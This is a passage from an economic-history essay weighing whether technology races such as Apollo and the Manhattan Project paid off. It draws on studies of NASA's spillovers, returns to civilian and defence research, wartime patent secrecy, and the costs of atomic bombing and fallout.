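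Official figures often count spending as a benefit, which is a simpler mistake. *NASA's economic benefit shown to reach all 50 states* (2022) reports that the agency's activities generated more than $71.2 billion in output in the 2021 fiscal year and supported more than 339,600 jobs. That output is about three times NASA's budget of about $23 billion that year, but it does not show a threefold return, because it includes what NASA bought, what its contractors bought from their suppliers, and what all their employees spent on groceries and rent. Readers can spot this error by asking whether the supposed benefit would be just as large if the project had failed. NASA's figures would have been much the same if it had paid the same companies to build the same rockets and scrap them.

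### How Kantor and Whalley traced the effect

Comparing places that received NASA's money with places that did not isn't enough to show what the money caused. NASA was in a hurry, so it hired companies that were already good at the relevant work, and those companies might have prospered anyway. Whalley calls this "harvesting" in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the research. The published version of the research, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025), appeared in the *American Economic Review* that September.

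Kantor and Whalley solved this by defining space technology by what the Soviet Union was doing. The two countries exchanged few goods and little knowledge, so Soviet engineers' choices reflected the demands of spaceflight and their own strengths rather than what American companies happened to do well. Kantor and Whalley took scientific terms from the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) regular assessments of Soviet space technology, now declassified, and searched for them in American patents from before 1958. If an industry's patents in a given county used similar terms, that industry had been working on technology relevant to spaceflight before the race began.

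They followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties through the manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992. Two of these count as space industries, transport equipment and electronics, which received nearly 90 per cent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. The calculation compares growth since 1958 in three ways at once. In simplified form,

effect = (space industries with high scores − space industries with low scores) − (other industries with high scores − other industries with low scores)

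Suppose electronics grew by 80 per cent in counties where it had a high score and by 35 per cent where it had a low one. Part of that 45-point gap could reflect a general advantage of inventive places. If the gap between high and low scorers in other industries was 5 points, subtracting it leaves 40 points to attribute to the space race. The method would fail if the favoured industries had already been growing faster, but the 1947 and 1954 censuses show almost no sign of this.

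In the interview, Kantor says that employment, output and capital in the industries NASA favoured grew by about 35 to 50 per cent relative to other industries. This growth is not by itself a spillover, because NASA was paying companies in those industries to do the work. A spillover would have appeared in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties, and Kantor and Whalley detected none in either.

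The contractors made more goods by using more workers and machines, but they did not become more productive. The estimated effect on their total factor productivity in the 2023 working paper was minus 4 per cent during the race and minus 2 per cent afterwards. The margins of error allow for gains of at most about 2 per cent in the first period and 4 per cent in the second. Whalley says that the effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s and 1970s, even though new technologies can take decades to produce gains.

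Kantor thinks this is because Apollo was an engineering project that "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". In 1966, while the race was still on, the economic historian Robert Fogel had doubted that research aimed at such a specific mission would produce much that was commercially useful.

### What one dollar bought

A fiscal multiplier is the extra output that one extra dollar of government spending produces. In the interview, Whalley puts the multiplier for the space race at about 0.3. The working paper's estimate had been 1.6, more than five times as high.

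The multiplier is extra output divided by extra NASA spending. According to the working paper, the favoured industries in each county received about $80 million more from NASA during the race, in 1958 dollars. A multiplier of 1.6 means they produced about $128 million more as a result. At 0.3, the same spending would have yielded $24 million.

Economic statistics value a rocket part at what NASA paid for it. If the multiplier is 1.6, a dollar spent on rocket parts gives the country a dollar's worth of rocket parts plus 60 cents' worth of other goods, perhaps because newly hired workers spend their wages or idle factories reopen. The programme then more than pays for itself, even if the Moon landings have no value in themselves. If the multiplier is 0.3, total output rises by only 30 cents. The country gets a dollar's worth of rocket parts but loses 70 cents' worth of other goods, because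 the engineers and machine tools came from other work. Some of the missing 70 cents could instead have gone to suppliers in other counties, but Kantor and Whalley estimated effects across counties in the working paper and found that they were close to zero on balance.

Whalley gives the lower figure in the interview without explaining the revision. The estimated growth rates barely changed. The working paper's estimates for the race years come to about 42 per cent for output, 52 per cent for employment and 36 per cent for capital, which fits the "35 to 50 percent" that Kantor quotes in 2025. So the revision probably lies in how they converted percentages into dollars. The working paper multiplied each percentage by an average, so the result depends heavily on which average is used. It also scaled up value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from suppliers, to total sales.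 Factories' sales are typically about twice their value added, so dropping that step alone would cut 1.6 to roughly 0.8. This is a guess, and it would still leave a large gap unexplained.

The abstract's wording changed with the number, from "meaningful economic effects" on the space industries in the original to "only modest" effects in the published version. The spillover argument depends on whether space spending did better than ordinary spending, and in neither version did it stimulate more output per dollar. In 2023 Kantor and Whalley compared their 1.6 with a typical local multiplier of 1.8 from other studies. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares the 0.3 with 0.6 to 0.8 for general government spending.

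The working paper also reports a social return of 77 per cent a year, which defenders of Apollo might prefer, but this figure is poor evidence of spillovers. A social return is the yearly gain to the whole economy, spillovers included, per dollar of research capital. The calculation treats the contractors' extra output as the return, and much of that output was the equipment NASA had ordered, so it comes close to counting spending as a benefit. The figure is well below the 140 to 210 per cent that ITIF (2025) reports from Fieldhouse and Mertens for non-defence federal research, much of it NASA's.

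### What a comparison between counties leaves out

Kantor and Whalley say their estimates of spillovers are probably too low. They studied NASA's contractors but not its spending at universities or its own research centres, where more of the basic science took place. They also looked only at manufacturing and left out spillovers to other countries.

Leaving out services seems more serious than leaving out universities. Universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of NASA's total workforce in 1965, so they would have needed extraordinary results to change the findings, although a few people doing basic science sometimes achieve them. Weather forecasters and broadcasters were among the first to use satellites, and neither would appear in a census of factories. But a country can launch weather satellites without sending anyone to the Moon, so these benefits come from spaceflight in general more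 than from Apollo.

The method could also miss the benefits of the microchip in particular, because it measures how far favoured places pulled ahead of others. If Apollo made chips cheaper for every company in America, every county gained and the comparison would not detect the gain. The productivity measure has a similar weakness because it relies on revenue. A chipmaker that learns to sell a better chip for a tenth of the price has become far more productive, but its revenue may not reflect that. Kantor and Whalley acknowledge that they cannot separate quantity, quality and price. They also compared whole industries nationally and found that those working for NASA had become larger but not more productive. They describe this as a weaker test, because anything else that happened to those industries at the time could distort it.

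### The favourable national estimates

Studies of the whole economy avoid this problem, and their results are more favourable to the space programme. *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado, Cropper and Rao, 2023) reports that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by 2.2 per cent on average after twenty years, compared with 0.9 per cent for activity since the 1980s. The figures come from a study in the same journal issue, *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity* (Corrado, Grassi and colleagues, 2023).

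That study fitted a model of the economy to three national series from 1960 to 2018: GDP, consumption and the production of the space industry. The important equation, simplified, is

new technologies = k × (space production)^μ

where k is a constant and μ measures the spillover. The estimate of μ averaged 0.30, so 10 per cent more space production creates about 3 per cent more new technologies, which companies adopt after a lag of about five years. The researchers let μ be negative, in case the space programme drew talent away from more useful work, so the positive sign came from the data.

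The equation treats space production as the only systematic source of new technology. It omits company laboratories and universities, and every other influence on technology enters as a random disturbance. American productivity grew fast in the 1960s, when space spending was high, and more slowly from the 1970s, when it was lower. The model will therefore tend to attribute the fast growth to space spending, whatever its real causes were. The auditors' doubts about the Chase study apply here too.

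The 2025 follow-up, cited earlier on solar cells, partly fixes this problem. Corrado and colleagues added an ordinary research sector and used more than 7 million patents to trace how later inventions cite space technology, directly or through a chain of other patents. They still find large effects. With the spillovers of the 1960s, a dollar of space spending eventually adds $6.00 to output, or $2.20 if later gains are discounted. (The $2.20 is unrelated to the earlier study's 2.2 per cent of GDP.) These are long-run totals, while Kantor and Whalley's 0.3 compares spending with output in the same period, so the figures conflict less than they appear to.

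But this model assumes that space production generates technologies and that some of these pass to other industries, and it sets the size of that flow to match the patent citations. The data can therefore change the size of the estimated spillover but could not have shown that there was none. A citation also shows only that two inventions are related, and the later one might have appeared without the earlier.

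The definition of "space" is a bigger problem for crediting Apollo. The study uses an official category that covers all aerospace manufacturing, including airliners and fighter jets. The dates also don't fit the Moon race. The ratio of aerospace patents to other patents peaked at about 2.8 per cent in the spring of 1960, then declined gradually through the Apollo years and beyond. The simulation of strong spillovers uses conditions from that same spring, a year before Kennedy announced his goal. Since patents take time to grant, many of the inventions must date from the 1950s. The study is reasonable evidence that Cold War aerospace work helped other industries, but it provides little evidence about whether racing to the Moon did.

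Corrado and colleagues object in turn that Kantor and Whalley's local focus misses knowledge that spreads slowly or outside manufacturing. The objection is fair, and there may have been a real national benefit. Its size is still very uncertain, because Kantor and Whalley's method, which best isolates NASA's influence, cannot detect benefits that everyone shared, and the methods that can detect them have trouble separating NASA's influence from other causes.

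### The value of the mission

Whalley himself advises against relying on spillovers to justify such programmes. In the American Economic Association interview, he suggests asking, "How much do you value sending someone to the moon and returning them?" He would likewise judge other missions by the value of completing them.

The multiplier helps answer his question. If a dollar of Apollo spending cost the country 70 cents' worth of other goods, the programme was worthwhile for anyone who valued the landing, including its prestige and science, at 70 cents or more per dollar spent. Many people would value it that highly, and they can defend the programme without spin-offs. For someone who cares nothing for the Moon, spillovers would have to be worth the full 70 cents, and the best place to look for them is probably the extra year or so of cheap microchips.

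## Compare the race with other ways of paying for research

A cheap microchip is just as useful whether the early orders that lowered its price came from a Moon programme or from hospitals. So even if a race produced a benefit sooner, its defenders still have to show that nobody could have bought the same benefit for less without a rival. Comparing defence research with civilian research is a good way to test this, because governments fund the first mainly because they have rivals and the second for many other reasons.

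### The argument that only a threat raises the money

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) argued that the armed forces were often the only customer willing to pay. He examined six general-purpose technologies (ones that many industries adopt and adapt, as they did electricity): aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. He concluded that each would have reached the market substantially later without military research and orders.

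He gave most of the credit to the orders. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers were thinking about a jet airliner, but early sales seemed unlikely to cover the cost of developing it. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight then solved the problem of paying for what became the Boeing 707. As late as 1960, military and related buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor without a rival to beat, but by 1953 the Army was paying for about half of the laboratory's work on developing it.

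Ruttan then considered whether companies or civilian government programmes might pay instead. Companies can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and other firms capture much of the gain from a really new technology. Civilian government programmes can wait, but American politicians kept cutting them. One that gave small businesses technical help lost its funding during the Vietnam War, and another barely survived the Congress elected in 1994. So Ruttan wondered whether anything short of a major war, or the threat of one, would raise enough money.

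Tyler Cowen, also an economist, makes a gentler version of this point in Marginal Revolution's *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (2014). He thinks the possibility of war makes governments concentrate on getting basic decisions right, such as whether to invest in science. He does not claim that fighting helps an economy.

Ruttan's view of private companies looks too pessimistic now that investors are investing heavily in AI. But he also mentioned that the Pentagon had supported AI research since the early 1960s, long before most people saw commercial promise in it, which fits his argument well.

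Ruttan acknowledged one large exception, biotechnology. For more than three decades from the late 1930s, private foundations, civilian science agencies and the national energy laboratories paid for almost all the research that led to it. When drug and farming companies became interested in the 1970s, they had to pay university laboratories for access to that research. American and Soviet agencies studying biological weapons also found that the expertise was in university and health laboratories. Ruttan expected biotechnology to produce the most important new technologies of the early twenty-first century, so by his own account the most important field had not needed military rivalry to develop.

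### What his critics dispute

The economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, objects that Ruttan seems to have picked his cases because he already knew the government had mattered in them. Cases chosen that way cannot show how often military money produces something useful. Higgs also wants to know the net payoff (military and commercial results minus government spending), which Ruttan never calculated. Ruttan conceded that the programmes were "inordinately expensive", and his book's final answer on whether it takes a war or a threat of war is only that "it may".

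Higgs considers the military label "almost incidental" because, in his view, Ruttan is describing government subsidies and purchases that happened to be largest in defence. If that is right, a civilian agency with the same budget could have achieved the same results. Higgs would not welcome this conclusion, because he expects politicians to waste money on any technology they back and prefers to rely on free markets.

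Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, calls Ruttan's standard of evidence low and looks for the alternatives that he left out. The space case is Brauer's best. The Army launched the first American satellite in January 1958 on a rocket developed from a missile. Six weeks later a different rocket, Vanguard, also reached orbit, and its designers had started from rockets for studying the weather. (The Navy's research laboratory ran the project, so even this alternative was not wholly civilian.)

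Ruttan estimated that without ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, the internet would have arrived at least a decade later. Brauer replies that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, took over some of ARPA's network research in the 1980s, and that the government could have given it the job from the start. He is less convincing on aircraft, where he suggests that without the First World War people might now travel by airship. German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, but they were slow and filled with flammable hydrogen. The Comet is a better counterexample. This British jet airliner entered service in 1952, six years before the 707, although its engines also owed a lot to military work.

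Brauer shows what governments could have funded, which doesn't answer Ruttan's question of what they would have funded. A civilian internet programme counts as a real alternative only if Congress might plausibly have paid for it. How much Congress's willingness to pay matters depends on how much benefit civilian research produces when Congress does fund it.

### What civilian research returns

Ruttan doubted that economists would ever have rigorous statistics on this. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens 2023, revised December 2025) has come closest to providing them for the United States. The main difficulty was that governments change research budgets for reasons that may themselves affect productivity. For instance, if Congress spends more on research during a recession, the recovery that follows can look like a result of the research.

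The researchers started with the money Congress approved rather than the money agencies spent, because people can react to a new budget long before anyone spends it. They found 257 large changes in the research budgets of five agencies between 1947 and 2019. For each one, they read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made it. They excluded 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus. They then used earlier figures for productivity, research, share prices and military plans to remove whatever an observer could have predicted. They treated what remained as budget surprises and tracked the economy for fifteen years after each.

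After a surprise increase in civilian research, productivity barely changes for several years and then rises slowly. An increase that adds 1 per cent to the government's research capital (the value of its past research, less what has become outdated) eventually raises total factor productivity in business by about 0.2 per cent. Patents and books on new technology increase before productivity does, as one would expect if the research caused the gain.

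Part of the 0.2 per cent comes from roads, schools and other public works that states and cities built in the same years. After allowing for these and fitting the whole fifteen-year path, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 per cent more research capital raises productivity by 0.11 per cent. Government research capital is worth about 6 per cent of GDP, so

yearly return = 0.11 × (GDP ÷ research capital) = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8

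An extra dollar of civilian research capital therefore adds about $1.80 to the country's output each year. Their reliable estimates of this social return range from 140 to 210 per cent, before subtracting about 16 per cent for research that goes out of date. They cite an estimate of 55 per cent for research by private companies. The figure depends on some debatable assumptions, including how fast research goes out of date and whether the rest of the economy gains as much as business does, but the return could be far lower and still be excellent.

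For defence research, the same method gives no clear answer. The estimates that correspond to 0.11 range from −0.13 to 0.20, with margins of error wide enough to allow a large benefit or none. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may limit the benefits. They also point out that up to 66 cents of each additional dollar of defence research goes to developing products, whereas up to 32 cents of each additional dollar of civilian research goes to basic research, which aims at new knowledge rather than a particular use. The benefits of defence research may also take more than fifteen years to appear.

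### Most of the civilian money went to NASA

These results seem to favour civilian research over racing, but most of the extra civilian money in the budget surprises went to NASA, which grew because of a race.

Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore repeated the analysis without NASA's budgets, and then with only NASA's budgets. Productivity rose by about the same amount both times, somewhat sooner without NASA and later with NASA alone. But the Moon programme caused some of the largest budget changes on record, so the estimates are much less precise without it. When they left out NASA and also tried to separate the effects of civilian and defence research, the result was too imprecise to be useful.

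A high return on NASA's research is also hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's weak results for its contractors, unless the benefits spread too widely for their comparison between counties to detect. The national estimate may overstate NASA's contribution, since the agency's budget had only one large rise and fall.

The estimate without NASA is less precise but more useful for judging whether a rival is necessary. It is based on medicine, energy and basic science, and it provides no evidence that a dollar spent on the Moon race produced more than a dollar spent in those fields.

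### Two more favourable studies of defence

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether defence research displaces private research, as it might if companies and the military compete for the same engineers. They compared 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and also studied French firms. Governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers combined changes in each country's total defence research with each industry's usual share of it. When a terrorist attack or a new president raises the total, aerospace gets far more of the increase than textiles, regardless of either industry's prospects.

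They found that 10 per cent more government research money leads companies to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own. In their 2020 working paper, they calculated that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of additional private research. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

The later gains in productivity were small. If defence research rose by an amount equal to 1 per cent of an industry's value added, the industry's annual productivity growth would go from 0.98 to 1.06 per cent. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of September 2001 added 0.005 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. They also warn that their results cannot show that defence research is the best way to encourage invention, because they did not compare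 it with other public research.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used 125 years of American data to follow what happened after news of a military build-up. Each extra dollar of government spending raised output by about a dollar at first and by $1.70 to $2 in total over fifteen years. Productivity and patents initially fell, then recovered. After ten years, research was the only type of public spending still clearly higher, and Antolin-Diaz and Surico conclude that it produced the lasting gains.

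The gains were even larger and lasted longer when increases in public research were isolated from military spending in general. These increases often came without a war, and the Korean War brought a surge of military spending without a surge of research. The increases cluster around the Manhattan Project, the founding of ARPA and the Moon programme, and President Reagan's plan for defence against nuclear missiles. This weakens the case for war more than the case for rivalry, because most of these efforts happened in peacetime but the government had an enemy in mind each time.

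However, research made up only about 3 per cent of government spending over the whole period, so a military build-up is an expensive way to fund research. The evidence is also limited, because 125 years of data contain only about eight separate fifteen-year periods. The long-run gains from military spending remain when any one or two of the three biggest wars are excluded, but become small and statistically insignificant when all three are.

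### Why the studies disagree about defence

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Antolin-Diaz and Surico studied all military spending and included both world wars. Fieldhouse and Mertens studied research budgets from 1947 onwards, and they accept that wartime research may have contributed to the fast growth of the 1950s. Moretti and colleagues compared industries in many countries, so their results need not match those for the American economy as a whole.

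The time horizon probably matters most. Moretti and colleagues relate companies' research to government funding in the previous year. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research grows soon after defence research increases. After about five years, the stock of private research is up by as much as 85 cents for each dollar added to the defence stock, but it later falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Defence money could therefore encourage private research for a few years without producing a lasting gain that Fieldhouse and Mertens could detect.

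### Secrecy

A government usually cannot hide inventions from a rival without hiding them from its own companies too, so the rivalry that leads it to fund research can also block the spillovers.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured this using American patents from the Second World War. From July 1940 the patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, on subjects from radar and codes to synthetic materials. At the end of November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the remaining orders except those on atomic energy.

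Companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for long periods, and Gross attributes this to a missing generation of follow-up inventions. At the chemical company DuPont, secrecy also seems to have kept inventions off the market for a while.

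Companies outside the wartime research programme changed direction the most, which helps explain how secrecy could do damage while invention flourished around OSRD's contractors. The contractors sold to the government and could learn from one another, but an outsider with a secret patent might have nobody to sell to.

Secrecy also kept information from spreading. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print elsewhere until after the war. The lost spillovers were therefore a result of successful secrecy, and better administration could not have prevented all of them. Gross does not estimate their total value. Patent data may also overstate the loss, because companies could have avoided secrecy orders by continuing to invent without applying for patents.

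Some secret work spreads eventually. Ruttan describes Corona, an American spy satellite programme so secret at first that the head of the CIA let people discuss its details only in person. By 1999, two researchers were arguing that almost every important computer mapping technology came at least partly from secret military and intelligence work like this. Military buyers have also spread knowledge on purpose. They wanted a second supplier for important semiconductors, which helped new firms enter the industry.

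### What a rival adds to the budget

None of these studies shows that having a rival makes a dollar of research more productive. The better argument for a race is that it leads governments to spend more on research. History supports this, since defence and NASA accounted for most federal research spending early in the Cold War.

But Congress also funds research for reasons other than rivalry. Some of the budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens examined were responses to Soviet missiles and Sputnik, while others were meant to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, develop cleaner energy or train more scientists. Funding motivated by rivalry can also disappear when the rivalry fades. After the Moon landing and the deployment of new nuclear forces, Congress cut back both NASA and defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that slower growth in government research accounts for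 a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown in productivity growth after the 1960s.

Whether a race's bigger budget makes up for a lower return depends on how much the government would invest without a rival. Suppose a rival would persuade a government to keep $100 billion invested in research that returns 50 per cent, or $50 billion, a year. Civilian research that returns 150 per cent a year would yield as much from about $33 billion. If the government would invest $40 billion in civilian research without a rival, the public is better off without the race, because it gets $60 billion a year and ties up $60 billion less. If the government would invest only $10 billion, the public gets $15 billion a year without the race. The race then yields $35 billion a year more, which has to be weighed against the extra $90 billion invested and any harm the race does.

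These returns are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for defence. But they illustrate why Ruttan's argument holds only if Congress would have spent so much less without a rival that the higher return on civilian research could not have made up the difference.

### Conditions that favour spillovers

Four conditions seem to help research benefit outsiders. None of these studies tested them separately, and the evidence for one of them, steady funding, is especially thin. A race affects each condition differently.

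| Condition | Evidence that it helps | What a race does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | It receives 34 cents of each civilian federal research dollar but 6 cents of each private one, and Fieldhouse and Mertens think this may explain the higher public return | Lowers its share, because racers need finished products; can raise the total if the budget grows enough |
| Openness | Gross found less follow-up invention after long secrecy | Lowers it between rivals; can raise it among allies and contractors |
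| Steady funding | Biotechnology had three decades of public and charitable money before companies joined in | Raises funding quickly, but often lowers it once the race ends |
| Many users | Ruttan describes how military orders helped semiconductors become a commercial product | Raises the number if civilians can use the same product; lowers it if the design suits only the military |

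## Count the harms in the same account: the Manhattan Project

Economists measure the return on research in output and productivity, and neither changes much when a weapons test gives somebody cancer twenty years later. Leaving out such harms hardly matters for most research, but an account of the Manhattan Project without them would omit much of what happened.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might yield an extremely powerful bomb and hinting that Germany was interested. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and built three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, the other material that can power a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion, or roughly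 $35 billion in today's prices.

### What civilians gained

Nuclear power is the largest civilian benefit, but the idea predates the project. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had applied for patents on producing energy from a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project showed that a controlled chain reaction works, built the enrichment plants, and trained the engineers.

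The Manhattan Project did not build anything like a power station. As What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* explains, heat was only a nuisance in the wartime plutonium reactors, so operators kept them cool. A power reactor needs fuel that withstands high temperatures for a long time. According to the Naval Submarine League, the knowledge needed to build one was still "scattered and buried in classified files" in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, started four new reactors to develop the technology, all using enriched uranium.

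Ruttan counted nuclear power among the technologies that military money brought forward. He was probably right, but nobody knows by how many years, and Hobart's suspicion that the bomb has saved lives on balance depends on that number. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, an average of 47,000 a year. If the bomb project brought nuclear power forward by ten years, it prevented very roughly 470,000 of those deaths.

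It may deserve less, because the bomb also hurt nuclear power's reputation. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, count only 11 deaths from the American nuclear industry in 70 years. They blame its slow growth on fear of radiation and on the public associating reactors with weapons. If they are right, the industry would have started later without the bomb but might have grown larger.

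Medical isotopes depended on the project less than nuclear power did. Doctors use these radioactive forms of ordinary elements to treat tumours or to follow a substance through the body. They were already treating leukaemia with radioactive phosphorus in the late 1930s and thyroid disease with radioactive iodine in 1941. Those isotopes came from cyclotrons, which fire particles at a target and make only small amounts. In August 1946 Oak Ridge began selling isotopes from its wartime reactor, which made them cheap and plentiful. Hospitals and researchers got a better supply some years sooner, though any research reactor could eventually have provided it.

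Weapons work also produced a lasting computing method. In 1946 Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician recovering from an illness, wondered what the chance of winning a game of solitaire was. Calculating it was too hard, but he could estimate it by playing many games and counting the wins. He and John von Neumann saw that a computer could follow neutrons through a bomb in the same way, using random numbers to decide each collision. People now use this Monte Carlo method in finance, engineering and medicine. Such calculations first ran on ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the Army had ordered to work out artillery tables. Bomb research therefore supplied a difficult problem but not the computer, and Ulam had his idea after the war.

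The laboratories that grew out of the project are another benefit. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, near Chicago, still do civilian research. In 1986 the Department of Energy, which had inherited an interest in how radiation damages genes, began the work that became the Human Genome Project. But governments can found large laboratories without a weapons program, as twelve European countries did in 1954 when they set up CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

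### How the Navy's hurry chose a reactor

A race can also determine which version of an invention people end up using. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, even though it is considered inferior to other designs.

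The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, wanted it quickly. His first nuclear submarine went to sea in January 1955. By then the government also wanted a civilian power station, and the United States, according to Physics Today, felt under pressure to compete with the Soviet Union. The fastest way to build the station was to adapt a naval design. Rickover's team had the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, running in less than four years. Milton Shaw, who led that team, took charge of the government's reactor development in 1964, so light-water reactors had a supporter in the office that funded competing designs.

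Cowan's mechanism is the same learning by producing that made microchips cheaper. Suppose the first reactor of design A costs $100 million, the first of design B costs $90 million, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 per cent. If the Navy builds eight of design A, the number built has doubled three times, so the cost falls to 100 × 0.9³, or about $73 million. A power company will then sensibly choose A, which increases A's lead, even though B would have cost about $66 million if eight of them had been built instead.

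Competition between manufacturers did not correct this. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early light-water plants at fixed prices and, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), lost heavily on 14 of them. Power companies took the low prices as a guide to what plants cost. They ordered most of the early plants before anyone had cost figures from finished ones.

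It is less clear that a better design lost. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's history and adds that gas-cooled reactors had once seemed likely to dominate. But Britain persisted with them and its second generation of reactors ran years late, while France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Canada did reasonably well with heavy-water reactors. Engineers got less practice with all of these designs than with light water, so nobody can compare them fairly.

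If Cowan is right, the calculation used for radar needs another subtraction:

race's contribution = (v × years gained) − (d × years the worse design lasts)

where v is again the invention's yearly value and d is how much less the chosen design is worth each year than the one it displaced. Ten years of early electricity worth $1 billion a year would be cancelled if the design were worse by $200 million a year for fifty years.

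### A rival that had already stopped

A country that is mistaken about its rival can end up racing alone. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. A bomb looked too many years away to affect the war, so Germany dropped the idea of a full-scale programme. The Americans did not know this. Their own project was just starting to grow, and by mid-1944 it employed more than 120,000 people.

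The mistake was reasonable until late 1944. That November an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb, and he left in December. He is the only scientist known to have quit because Germany was not close to a bomb. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled that some who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on publicly stated terms, but they too had kept working after Germany surrendered in May.

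The project then helped to create a real rival. The Soviet Union had a small bomb programme during the war and made it urgent after Hiroshima. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, uses this history to argue that an American crash programme in AI could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. Americans also overestimated the new rival, building missiles faster in the late 1950s because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the autumn of 1961, their own intelligence showed that it had only a few long-range missiles.

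### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020) that published death tolls differ by a factor of about two. They cluster around two totals, according to *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Bunk's extract from his longer article. American estimates from the 1940s came to about 110,000, while a 1977 re-estimate led largely by Japanese scientists came to about 210,000. Wellerstein considers both honest and sees no good reason to average them.

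People who defend the bombings argue that they saved more lives than they took by ending the war. Japan's war council remained evenly split over surrender even after the second bomb, and the emperor had to decide. In his broadcast of 15 August he spoke of a "new and most cruel bomb". An invasion planned for November would have killed many soldiers and civilians on both sides, although Wellerstein notes that estimates range from tens of thousands of casualties to millions. People in China and South-East Asia were also dying while the war continued.

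Critics reply that Japan was already close to surrender. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the bombs, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Some historians think the survey's own interviews do not support such confidence. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help negotiate peace. When the emperor explained the surrender to his troops on 17 August, he mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb.

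These shocks came within four days, so their effects are very hard to separate. The bombs probably helped end the war, and they are more likely to have shortened it by weeks or months than by years. If the war was killing 100,000 people a month across Asia, ending it two months sooner would have saved about as many people as the bombs killed on the higher estimate. But the bombing also has to be compared with other options the United States had, such as waiting for the Soviet attack or promising that Japan could keep its emperor. Comparing death tolls also can't settle whether it is ever right to kill civilians deliberately to save others.

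### Deaths from fallout

Nuclear powers exploded 504 devices at 13 main atmospheric test sites, with a combined force of 440 megatons of TNT. Wind and rain carried the debris around the world, according to three National Cancer Institute scientists in American Scientist (2006). In the United States, radioactive iodine fell on pasture and reached children through cows' milk.

The highest doses came from one American test in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The explosion was larger than expected, and the wind carried its fallout over inhabited islands. Scientists estimate that testing will eventually cause 219 thyroid cancers among some 14,000 people on the less heavily exposed islands, in addition to the 126 that would normally have occurred. The Atomic Energy Commission later let people return to Rongelap, one of the worst-affected islands. One of its officials called the island "by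 far the most radioactively contaminated place on earth" and looked forward to measuring how much radioactivity the returning residents absorbed.

ICAN and IPPNW Germany's *The Devastating Consequences of Nuclear Testing* (2023) estimates about 430,000 extra cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and at least 2 million in the long run. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* adds a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. All three organisations campaign against nuclear weapons, and the 2 million figure is a projection over a very long period.

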